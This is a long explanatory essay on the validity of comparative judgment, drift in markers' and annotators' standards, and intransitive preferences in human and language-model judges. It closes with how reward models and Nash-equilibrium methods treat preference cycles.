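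Studies have chosen judges for their subject knowledge, teaching experience or skill at assessment. Pollitt suggested in 2012 that parents, politicians and journalists could also take part, and that their choices could be left out if they didn't fit the rest. Kelly and colleagues point out that this defines an expert as anyone who agrees with the panel. Novices who all favour long answers would then count as experts, and a mathematician who joined them and noticed the errors might not.

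Kelly and colleagues also see a contradiction in removing misfits, the judges whose choices differ most from the others'. Advocates praise comparative judgment for combining different expert views, yet some of them discard the experts who disagree most. Removal makes sense if a judge was careless, but researchers usually explain misfits as people with a different idea of quality.

The evidence on training is mixed, which makes the definition harder still. Kelly and colleagues cite Jones and Wheadon's pupils as untrained judges who matched experts, and another study in which judges with no guidance did as well as those with guidance. But Whitehouse and Pollitt found that untrained judges needed experience of teaching at the relevant level to judge consistently. Panels of experts can also differ, as when judges from Britain, Sweden and the United States valued different things in design portfolios.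 For high-stakes exams, Kelly and colleagues also object that a school-leaver who loses a university place will want a better explanation than that the experts preferred someone else's work.

Jones and Inglis (2023) of Loughborough University, where much of this work took place, replied in a blog post, *The validity of comparative judgement*, after the journal declined to publish responses. They agree that intrinsic validity would be a poor basis for changing how exams work, but deny that they ever relied on it. They point out that they have repeatedly checked scores from comparisons against other tests, marks and grades. They also report checking whether the scores reflect things they should not measure. Written communication predicted mathematics scores for primary pupils but not for secondary pupils, so judges of the primary work may have been rewarding good writing as well as good mathematics.

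Jones and Inglis treat the novice studies as further evidence of validity, reasoning that if people without mathematics can't reproduce the experts' ranking, the experts must be using their mathematics. They describe the non-experts' judgments in the calculus and proof studies as unreliable and only modestly correlated with the experts'. That description is fair for the proof study but fits the calculus study less well, since the only reliability figure for those novices was 0.97 and their correlation with the experts was higher than Jones and Alcock had expected. By the same reasoning, a small gap between novices and experts should count as evidence that the experts may be judging the presentation.

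The later paper *Validity objections to comparative judgement* (Jones, 2024) answers the objections one by one. Jones accepts that researchers should be clearer about who counts as an expert, and that removing misfitting judges undermines the appeal to collective expertise. Jones would remove judges only rarely, for example when they appear to have rushed. Jones cites the 0.86 and −0.02 from the fractions study to answer the claim that nobody has shown comparing to be better than grading. But Jones and Wheadon, who wrote that study together, had said that the slider did not represent ordinary marking. Wheadon worked for No More Marking, the company whose website the pupils used.

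Jones attributes peers' close agreement with experts largely to the number of judgments, because researchers can usually collect many more from students than from experts. In the fractions study, for example, pupils made 1,983 comparisons and experts made 400. In the calculus study, however, students and experts made equal numbers of judgments, and their results still correlated at 0.77. Extra judgments also cannot correct errors that a whole panel shares. Jones acknowledges that advocates of comparative judgment wrote the vast majority of the literature on its use in education, and calls for more work by sceptics.

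## Repeated measurements: how judges' standards drift

An examiner who marks scripts for three weeks may apply a different standard at the end than at the beginning. Researchers call this change rater drift. It affects any comparison of results from different times, such as between this year's exam grades and last year's, or between a new AI model's ratings and its predecessor's.

A judge can change in severity, in how much of the scale they use, or in what they reward. Suppose a marker scores essays out of 10. Essay A deserves 9 for argument and 4 for style, and essay B deserves 7 for both. On Monday the marker weights argument at 80% and style at 20%, so A gets 8 and B gets 7. The table shows what the same marker might give on Friday after each kind of change.

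| The marker | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 8 | 7 |
| On Friday, 2 marks harsher | 6 | 5 |
| On Friday, with marks bunched halfway towards 5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| On Friday, giving argument only 40% of the weight | 6 | 7 |

If B was marked on Monday and A on Friday, B gets 7 and A gets 6 or 6.5, so any of these changes puts B ahead. If the marker compares the two essays on Friday, harshness and bunching do no damage because A stays ahead. The change in weights still puts B ahead, so comparing the essays in one sitting doesn't help if Monday's weights were the right ones.

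Comparison protects against bunching only when the marker still sees the full difference between essays but avoids the ends of the scale. If the essays have begun to look more alike to the marker, comparisons become noisier too. Halving the perceived gap between two essays would reduce the chance of picking the better one from 76%, the figure in the earlier severity example, to 64%.

### How much examiners change

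Studies have found drift in different directions. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) reviews several of them. Congdon and McQueen (2000) followed ten raters who scored the writing of 8,285 elementary school pupils over one week. Nine became more severe and one more lenient. Pinot de Moira and colleagues (2002) also found increasing severity among 78 raters who marked English tests for several weeks, but the effect was small.

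Markers became more lenient during the 2008 English writing tests for 14-year-olds in England. The National Assessment Agency's *Changes in the severity of marking* compared their marks with an expert panel's at a series of checks. On the shorter writing task, new markers' marks were initially 0.9 of a mark below the panel's on average, and experienced markers' were 0.4 below. By the fifth check, the new markers' average had risen by half a mark and the experienced markers' by a quarter, bringing both closer to the panel's. Most of the other changes were not statistically significant. The markers knew these scripts were being checked and that they could lose the work if they did poorly, so they may have marked other scripts less carefully.

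Ratings can also rise outside exams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes research in which judges on a dance show gave higher scores as they gained experience, and teachers gave higher grades the longer they taught a course. The researchers think that rating gets easier with practice and that people mistake this ease for quality in what they rate.

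An average can hide changes in individual markers, because those who become harsher offset those who become more lenient. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) studied national curriculum tests. Baird and colleagues report that it found no overall trend but large variation within individual markers. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) used 28 check essays to track 101 raters on a 2002 American exam in English literature. A small proportion of the raters drifted significantly, some towards severity and some towards leniency, and the change usually appeared at a single check instead of building up. Some raters also changed in accuracy, and others in how they used the scale.

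Differences between raters can also shrink. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated raters' severity in five successive periods while team leaders received feedback to pass on to them. The raters' severity drifted towards the mean.

A marker's severity in one year is a poor predictor of their severity in the next. Baird and colleagues analysed geography and psychology exams from 2009 to 2011 and found no evidence of drift within a marking period. Markers' severity correlated moderately between years in geography, but not significantly in psychology. They note that high correlations were unlikely anyway, because the markers differed little in severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which followed raters of a national exam from 2002 to 2014, also found that individual raters'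 characteristics were unstable.

The effect on students' results may still be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimates that drift changed scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in that result, but the estimate is consistent with the small average effects in other studies.

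### The essays marked just before

Marks can also shift from one essay to the next, much as answers do in experiments with tones. In 1975, Hales and Tokar had college students mark the same mediocre essays after good or poor ones. The mediocre essays got higher marks after poor essays, which is a contrast effect. Other researchers later found similar results in their own experiments.

Professional markers seem to do the opposite, moving their marks towards those they have just given, which is called assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) found this in 146,727 marks that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam, although more experienced raters did it less. A computer distributed the essays at random, so a strong essay was no more likely than a weak one to follow other strong essays. The paper measured recent marks by counting how many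 of a rater's previous nine were in the top band, 16 to 20 out of 20. It describes a similar pattern in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, where successive athletes' scores correlated at 0.31 after allowing for order of appearance.

The earlier experiments used untrained people who made only a few judgments. In 2011, Attali found assimilation among professional raters and suggested that they judge partly automatically. Slow drift in severity may also explain some of the assimilation, because a rater who is generous for an hour will give a run of high marks whatever the quality of the essays.

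Comparing two essays cancels some of this influence, as it does with severity. The judge may still favour an essay because it appears first or second, so researchers need to vary the order. Exam boards reduce the problem in ordinary marking by splitting up each student's script. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues explain in *A review of literature on marking reliability research* (2013) that when markers receive single answers in random order, the answers that come before a student's work differ from question to question. A student is then less likely to lose marks on every question for the same reason.

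### Checking against a known standard

Exam boards look for drift by giving markers some work whose correct mark the board has already decided. In the system that Baird and colleagues studied, the chief examiner marked a set of answers in advance, and the software mixed these seeded answers into each marker's work without identifying them. Boards can retrain or dismiss markers who disagree with the expert too often, or have their work re-marked, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes. Supervisors also re-mark samples of ordinary work, but this check is weaker when they can see the original mark, because they then disagree with it less.

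The choice of seeds determines which changes a board can detect. If an answer worth 12 now gets 10, the marker has probably become harsher. To detect bunching, the board needs both weak and strong seeds, because the weak ones' scores will rise and the strong ones' will fall. To detect a marker who has started to reward style over argument, it needs a well-argued answer in poor prose, or a fluent one with a bad argument. If the best-argued seeds are also the best written, a marker who now looks only at style will still pass the check. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, used benchmark essays with agreed ratings to look for changes in severity, accuracy and use of the scale. A rater's accuracy could fall because the rater was rewarding something new, or only because the rater was tired.

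Boards can also re-mark a sample of last year's scripts, but the way they choose the sample can make standards seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers deserve 1 point and 100 deserve 2, and that markers are wrong 10% of the time. The markers will give 2 points to 180 answers, half of which don't deserve it. If the board then re-marks 50 answers that got 1 point and 50 that got 2, about 25 of the 2s will drop to 1, but only five or six of the 1s will rise to 2. The new markers will look harsher, although their standard is the same. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) recommends comparing the re-marks with second marks from the original year, for answers that first received the same score. This method worked in the paper's simulations, unlike the usual analysis.

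Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes*, compared two ways of training ten history examiners to apply a standard before they started marking. One was the usual practice with a mark scheme. In the other, examiners ranked essays from best to worst and then learned to turn the ranking into marks. They marked 50 essays after each kind of training, and their marks were significantly more reliable overall after the usual training. Ranking did slightly better only for very good and very bad essays.

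Researchers can use last year's scripts as anchors in a comparison exercise. This year's judges then see both sets of work, so nobody has to remember how strict last year's judges were.

### Fifty years of A-level mathematics

Jones, Wheadon and colleagues used direct comparison in *Fifty years of A-level mathematics* (2016) to investigate whether A-level mathematics grades had become easier to get. Earlier researchers had tried re-marking old scripts. But in a 1980 study by Christie and Forrest, examiners applied 1973 criteria to scripts from 1963, and so ignored good work that no longer fitted the syllabus.

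Jones and colleagues split 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, with grades of A, B or E (the lowest pass), into 546 answers to single questions. A researcher retyped every question and rewrote every answer by hand so that judges could not recognise old paper or handwriting. The judges were 20 doctoral students in mathematics who had first passed a test of similar questions. Each made 250 comparisons within two weeks, choosing "the better mathematician" each time. None guessed the purpose of the study.

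Scripts from the 1960s did better than later ones with the same grade. A student with a B in 2012 seemed about as good as one with an E in the 1960s. The whole decline appeared between 1968 and 1996, a period for which the archive had no scripts. Scripts from 2012 scored 0.29 higher on the comparison scale than those from 1996, but with only 24 scripts the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.54 to 1.12. The study therefore found no sign of a decline after 1996, but it could easily have missed one.

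Because the same judges compared all the work over a short period, the severity of examiners in 1964 could not affect the scores. But the judges were comparing answers to different questions, and Jones and colleagues worried that a full answer to an easy question might look better than a partial answer to a hard one. So they wrote a perfect answer to each question and had 18 of the judges compare those. If judges had favoured easy questions, the order of the years should have reversed for the perfect answers. Instead, the 1960s came out ahead again, and the scores for the perfect answers correlated at 0.68 with those for the students' answers to the same questions.

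Jones and colleagues take this as support for a real change in standards, and it does make a bias towards easy questions unlikely. But the perfect answers all came from the same imaginary student, so the questions alone were enough to make the 1960s look better. Judges may have given credit for harder questions, which students in 2012 had no chance to answer. The results fit the claim that a given grade once required more impressive mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence that students in 2012 would have done worse on the old paper if they had been taught the old way.

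The comparison also depends on the values of present-day mathematicians. If a new syllabus replaces long algebraic arguments with a wider range of topics, they have to decide which is worth more, and examiners in 1964 might have decided differently. Jones and colleagues accept that they could not separate the effects of these values, or of changes in the syllabus, from a change in students' performance. Jones, Foster and Hunter (2022), in *Comparing examination standards without graded candidate scripts*, tried to repeat such results using only the exam papers, and found that they still had to typeset the papers in a consistent format because appearance also affects judgments.

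### Changing criteria for AI output

People who evaluate AI output may not begin with a settled standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a language model's output. The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also led them to change their criteria, which the researchers called "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs participants had seen, so better instructions written in advance would not have prevented the drift.

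More recent measurements mostly come from people who label text or images, not from people who compare AI outputs. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a clear change in severity. Two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and one of them called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the examples came in random order, the jump should affect comparisons between groups of papers less than the overall rate. The researchers also hid 80 repeated examples in each annotator's work. One annotator gave the repeat the same label 61 times, and the other did so 67 times.

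Repetition may also make annotators less discriminating. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, and runs of the same label grew longer. Annotators also confused negative with neutral tweets more often in late batches. Haste doesn't seem to explain the disagreements, because annotators spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they didn't.

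Large losses of accuracy within a session seem to be rare, at least in simple tasks. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 images whose correct labels were known. Only 18 workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance would produce one or two such cases. Two of the three workers whose drift the paper examines closely passed the attention checks meant to catch careless work.

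An unchanged model judge does not get tired, but developers often replace models. Donoghue and Sgammato note that a revised version of an automated scoring system raises the same questions as a new group of human markers. Testing a model twice in quick succession cannot answer those questions. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), models agreed with their own earlier labels more than a person did with theirs, but the models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the person's were months apart.

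### When nobody knows the right answer

Having a judge label the same items again can show that their judgments have changed, but not whether they have improved. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in texts and later relabelled some of the texts. Their agreement with their own earlier labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, averaged 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. These low figures are not necessarily a bad sign, because, as the paper points out, perfect agreement would have meant that nobody had learned anything. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that annotators may sometimes have had no real preference to begin with, so some changed labels may not reflect a changed standard.

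The markers of the 2008 writing tests became both more lenient and more accurate. Researchers could tell only because experts had marked the check scripts. As Tisi and colleagues explain, the "correct" mark for an essay is usually a senior examiner's mark or the average of several markers' marks. Such a mark is a reasonable anchor when the people who set it understand the work. Suppose annotators are comparing long AI-written proofs that nobody can fully check, and at first they prefer the most fluent one. If one annotator later finds a gap in that proof and changes their mind, the correction will count as drift when measured against an anchor based on the original consensus, and retraining the annotator to match that anchor would restore the mistake.

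Developers can use easier outputs as anchors because experts can establish which are right. But an annotator may judge short proofs by their logic and long ones by their fluency, so steady results on short proofs are weak evidence that the annotator judges long ones consistently. Developers can also have annotators compare an old model's output directly with a new one's, as the mathematicians did with A-level scripts. This removes the effect of changes in severity, but if annotators have come to prefer longer answers, the new model may win just by writing more.

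## Consistency tests: what intransitive choices reveal

An annotator who prefers proof A to proof B, B to C, and C to A cannot be ranking all three by quality. Developers can find such a cycle without knowing which proof is correct and without repeating a comparison, so counting cycles is an appealing test for work that nobody can grade. But the count is hard to interpret, because competent judges sometimes produce cycles and incompetent ones may produce none.

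### Counting cycles

Comparing three items in pairs takes three comparisons, which can turn out in eight ways. Six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge who flips a coin for every choice therefore produces a cycle in a quarter of such sets, on average.

With more items, researchers can count cycles from the number of times each item wins. In every set of three without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 sets, so adding this up over all items gives the number of sets without a cycle.

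Suppose a judge compares every pair among seven items, which takes 21 choices. The seven items form 35 sets of three. In each set, either one item beats both others or the choices form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An item with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 sets. If the items have 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, these counts add up to 15 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1, or 35, so there are no cycles. If every item has three wins, the counts add up to only 21, which leaves 14 cycles, the most that seven items allow.

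Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, turned the count into a coefficient of consistency. For an odd number of items n, with d cycles of three, it is

1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

For seven items, n³ − n is 336, so the coefficient is 1 − d/14, where d is the number of cycles. It is 1 with no cycles and 0 with 14. A judge who flips a coin for each comparison averages 35/4, or 8.75, cycles and a coefficient of 0.375, so a coefficient well above 0 doesn't by itself show that the judge can tell the items apart. The number of items also matters, because a coin-flipper avoids cycles completely about once in 400 attempts with seven items but three times in four with three.

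Large sets cause a different problem. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the largest possible share of cycles among n items as (n + 1)/(4(n − 2)), based on work by Morrison. This is 40% for seven items but only 26% for 101. With 101 items, the most inconsistent judge possible would therefore look almost the same as a coin-flipper.

The number of cycles also depends heavily on which choices are wrong. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober consider 102 items in perfect order with a single choice reversed. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the best and the worst.

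### Transitivity when choices vary

Judges don't always make the same choice twice, so researchers also define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose judges choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical models, gives three conditions for how often judges should choose A over C.

| Condition | A must beat C at least | In this example |
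|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | half the time | 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | as often as the smaller of the two figures | 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | as often as the larger of the two figures | 80% |

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong condition. Here it predicts 90%, because it adds the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C.

Choices can violate the strong condition without being inconsistent. Suppose judges compare an essay, a copy of it with one spelling mistake corrected, and a different essay of about the same quality. They might choose the corrected copy over the original 95% of the time, the original over the different essay 55% of the time, and the corrected copy over the different essay 56% of the time. The strong condition requires the last figure to be at least 95%, but these choices are reasonable because a tiny difference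 is easy to see between two otherwise identical essays and hard to see between two unlike ones.

The moderate condition allows for this. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2024) proves that choices satisfy the condition when they depend on the gap in value divided by a measure of how different the items are. Thurstone's general equation can work this way because it includes the correlation between a judge's impressions of two items, but Case V and the Bradley–Terry model cannot.

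### Noise and shifting criteria

The simplest cause of cycles is noise between items of similar quality. If three items are spaced 1 point apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, their comparisons form a cycle 13% of the time. If they are spaced 3 points apart, the rate falls to about 0.5%. Under this model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, even when the items differ in quality, so a judge who keeps producing the same cycle in the same direction is not just making random errors.

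Tversky showed how a judge could make intransitive choices by shifting between criteria. Suppose an employer thinks intelligence matters more than experience but distrusts small differences in test scores. The employer picks the candidate with the higher IQ if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced candidate otherwise. Candidate A has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, B has 123 and four years, and C has 126 and two years. The employer picks A over B and B over C for their experience, but C over A for intelligence.

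Tversky tested whether people behave like this with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, invited back the eight whose early choices suggested a cycle, and had them choose from each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions.

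Six of the eight students violated weak transitivity, five of them significantly according to Tversky's analysis. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when the gambles were neighbours in the series, but only 15% of the time when they were the two extremes.

In a second experiment, which was closer to assessment, Tversky had 15 students, again selected for the expected pattern, compare college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Their choices formed cycles in 31% of the sets of three applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30%, while the best-fitting weakly transitive model predicted 20%. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One, shown the record, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but agreed that the threshold rule was a reasonable way to choose.

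Tversky also proved a more general result about judges who compare two items one quality at a time and add up the advantages. With three or more qualities, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size, so judges who ignore small differences can choose in cycles. A marker who instead gives each item a single score always produces a ranking. Showing two answers side by side may encourage judges to compare them quality by quality, and so produce cycles that separate marking would avoid. Tversky doubted that judges who ignore small differences were irrational, since doing so saves effort and usually approximates their preferences well.

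### Consistent judges in an inconsistent panel

A panel can produce a cycle even if none of its members does. Suppose three judges compare three explanations. One cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. Another cares about clarity and ranks them B, C, A. The third cares about completeness and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

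If three judges ranked three items at random, the probability of a majority cycle would be 1 in 18. Cycles become more likely as the list gets longer, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of AI responses grows. Real annotators agree more than random rankings do, so these probabilities probably overstate how often cycles occur in practice.

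*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models using their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It decides which of two models is better by a vote among three measurements, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three measurements produced a cycle. The search covered every set of three from a list of six, so finding one cycle was not difficult. But the values of all the measurements were known, so ignorance cannot explain any of these cycles. They arose because different models did better on different measurements.

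### The challenge to Tversky

Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that one person's choices can resemble a panel's. In their example, a student repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. The adviser teaches in three different buildings during the week and always picks the place nearer to that day's classroom. Over the term, the adviser chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. These totals violate weak transitivity, even though the adviser has a consistent order of preference on any given day.

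They therefore proposed a different condition. If a person always has some definite ranking in mind, though not always the same one, then for any three items

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so they pass. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, would fail with a total of 1.1 despite satisfying weak transitivity.

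When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's gambling data, only one of the eight students violated it significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only one student violated the condition significantly, on two of the sets. They also point out that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found only one significant violation even of weak transitivity.

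Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking at random for each choice. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak transitivity in predictable ways. These violations are compatible with Regenwetter and colleagues' view, because someone whose ranking changes can also violate weak transitivity.

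The results in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) are harder to explain away. Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries to encourage cycles, using the fact that A can usually pay more than B, and B usually more than C, while C usually pays more than A. For example, let lottery A pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B pay 1, 6 or 8, and C pay 3, 5 or 7. A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, as does B against C, and C against A. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern in lotteries of this kind, even after they considered transitive explanations. Individuals probably can have cyclic preferences, then, but the evidence that they often do outside specially designed tasks is weak.

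Regenwetter and colleagues' condition is too weak a test for judges. A judge who flips a coin satisfies it, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. One of their students produced 55 cycles in 200 sets of three, close to the 50 expected from coin-flipping, but did not significantly violate the condition.

### Why few cycles do not mean good judgment

A judge who always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. If A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C, so the coefficient of consistency is 1. The same is true of any judge who ranks items on one obvious feature, as novices with no better guide may do. A low number of cycles is therefore evidence that a judge's criterion is stable, but not that it is correct. The coefficient could even rise because a judge has stopped trying to follow the proofs and now ranks them by length.

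The review of paired-comparison models mentions researchers who used transitivity to check how reliable experts were. This check makes sense when there is other reason to think the judges understand the subject. Without that, the same number of intransitive choices can have very different explanations.

| How the judge chooses | Cycles | Choices when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the longer answer | None | The same |
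| Guesses | A quarter of sets of three | The same half the time |
| Recognises quality, but the answers are almost equally good | Nearly a quarter | The same slightly more than half the time |
| Weighs several qualities and ignores small differences | Some, repeatedly in the same direction | Mostly the same |

Repeating the comparisons can distinguish a judge who shifts between criteria from one who guesses, but not a guesser from an expert comparing answers of almost equal quality. To tell those two apart, researchers could add answers that differ more widely in quality, which would make the expert's cycles rarer but not the guesser's. But someone would have to know that the added answers differed in quality.

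### Cycles in AI preference data

Researchers have published cycle rates for models that judge AI output, but such rates for human annotators are scarce. Many preference datasets contain only two responses to each request, and a cycle needs three. Annotators who rank several responses cannot produce a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

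The best recent figures for people come from moral choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, analysed data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. They described the human choices with a mixture of rankings equivalent to about 2.6 equally common ones. This figure measures the variety of rankings, not how often choices form cycles, and it may only reflect disagreement among the many people who took part.

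Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested model judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had two OpenAI models compare responses to the varied instructions in the AlpacaEval test, showed the judges each pair in both orders, and averaged the results. The table shows how often a judge's preferences among three models' responses were intransitive.

| The three models whose responses were compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
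|---|---|---|
| All far apart in performance | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the others close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| One clearly worst, the others close | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the models being compared were closest, as we would expect if noise caused the inconsistency. GPT-3.5-Turbo was about equally inconsistent in every case. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell good responses from bad ones and chose mostly by biases, such as favoring a particular position on the page. Both judges are several generations old. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found an inconsistency rate of 2.0% for labels from GPT-4o, a later model, but on different data, so the lower figure is weak evidence of improvement. Better instructions may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers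 tried six prompt templates with limited success.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the inconsistencies of seven more recent models. Each model compared every pair in sets of 50 items, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation. The tasks covered moral dilemmas, jokes, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. For almost every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong transitivity by more than independent noise around a single ranking would allow. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

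Chawla and colleagues explain intransitive choices by proposing that a model trained on text and feedback from many people has absorbed several rankings, each consistent in itself. This is plausible for moral questions, but city populations have only one correct order. The choices of OLMo 3 7B, a small model, still fitted a mixture equivalent to 4.9 rankings of the cities, while one ranking was enough for each of the two Gemma models. Different values can't explain OLMo's result, so at least some of its rankings must contain factual mistakes. Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible sources of intransitivity, correlated noise and comparison on several dimensions, but they model only the mixing of rankings.

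### What a reward model does with a cycle

A reward model gives each response one score, and no set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. If a Bradley–Terry model can set each response's score freely, it fits best when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose annotators compare each pair equally often and choose A over B in two-thirds of comparisons, and likewise B over C and C over A. Every response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score, just as three equally good responses would.

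Uneven cycles are more misleading. Suppose annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores put A 0.42 above B and B 0.42 above C. They predict that annotators will choose A over C 70% of the time, but annotators do so only 40% of the time. A language model trained to maximise the fitted score would always give response A, although most annotators prefer C to A.

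The scores also depend on how often the annotators compared each pair. In the even cycle, if they compared A with B four times as often as the other pairs, A would get the highest score and B the lowest. If they compared B with C most often, B would get the highest score. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) proposes a way to check for violations of transitivity and warns that results from single-score models can be difficult to interpret when they occur.

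A single score can still usefully summarize how well an item does against a particular set of opponents. Xu and colleagues found that ranking models by their win rate against one fixed opponent gave different orders depending on the opponent. When they compared every model with every other and combined the results using a Bradley–Terry model, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

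### Methods without a single score

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the assumption that each response has one score. Developers train a model that takes two responses and predicts how often annotators would prefer one to the other, so it can represent cycles. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a language model whose responses are predicted to win at least half the time against any other model's.

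In the uneven cycle above, the equilibrium is to give responses A and C four times in nine each, and B once in nine. Against this mixture, A, B and C each win exactly half the time. The method therefore takes account of the annotators' preference for C over A, which the single score hid. However, each user gets one response chosen at random from the mixture, and may have preferred another.

Dropping the single score also makes learning harder, because each pair then has its own probability and there are far more pairs than responses. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong transitivity is enough to estimate these probabilities well, but that moderate and weak transitivity do not allow meaningful estimation. Models that predict preferences for pairs must therefore rely on other regularities in the responses.

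Chawla and colleagues' method still uses scores, but gives each item a separate score for each ranking in the mixture. It often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. If the rankings reflect different values, developers still have to decide how much weight to give each one, but if they reflect different misunderstandings, none may be worth following.

Both approaches represent judges' choices more faithfully, but neither can correct a mistake the judges share. If annotators always prefer the longer of two responses, their choices contain no cycle, and the Nash equilibrium is to always give the longest response.

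## Preference labels: comparisons and ratings of AI output

Developers can train a reward model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. The fairest way to decide between the two kinds of label is to have the same people produce both for the same items.

### Comparing and rating the same items

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, which were not AI output. The paintings fell into three categories, including landscapes, and five experts judged each category on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that showed what the scores meant. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category and could call a tie.

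| Measure | Comparing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between each expert's ranking and the panel's | 0.78–0.92 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Average correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42% | 29% |
| Sets of a high, a medium and a low painting in the right order | 92% | 86% |
| Total time for all 15 experts | 108 hours | 7 hours |

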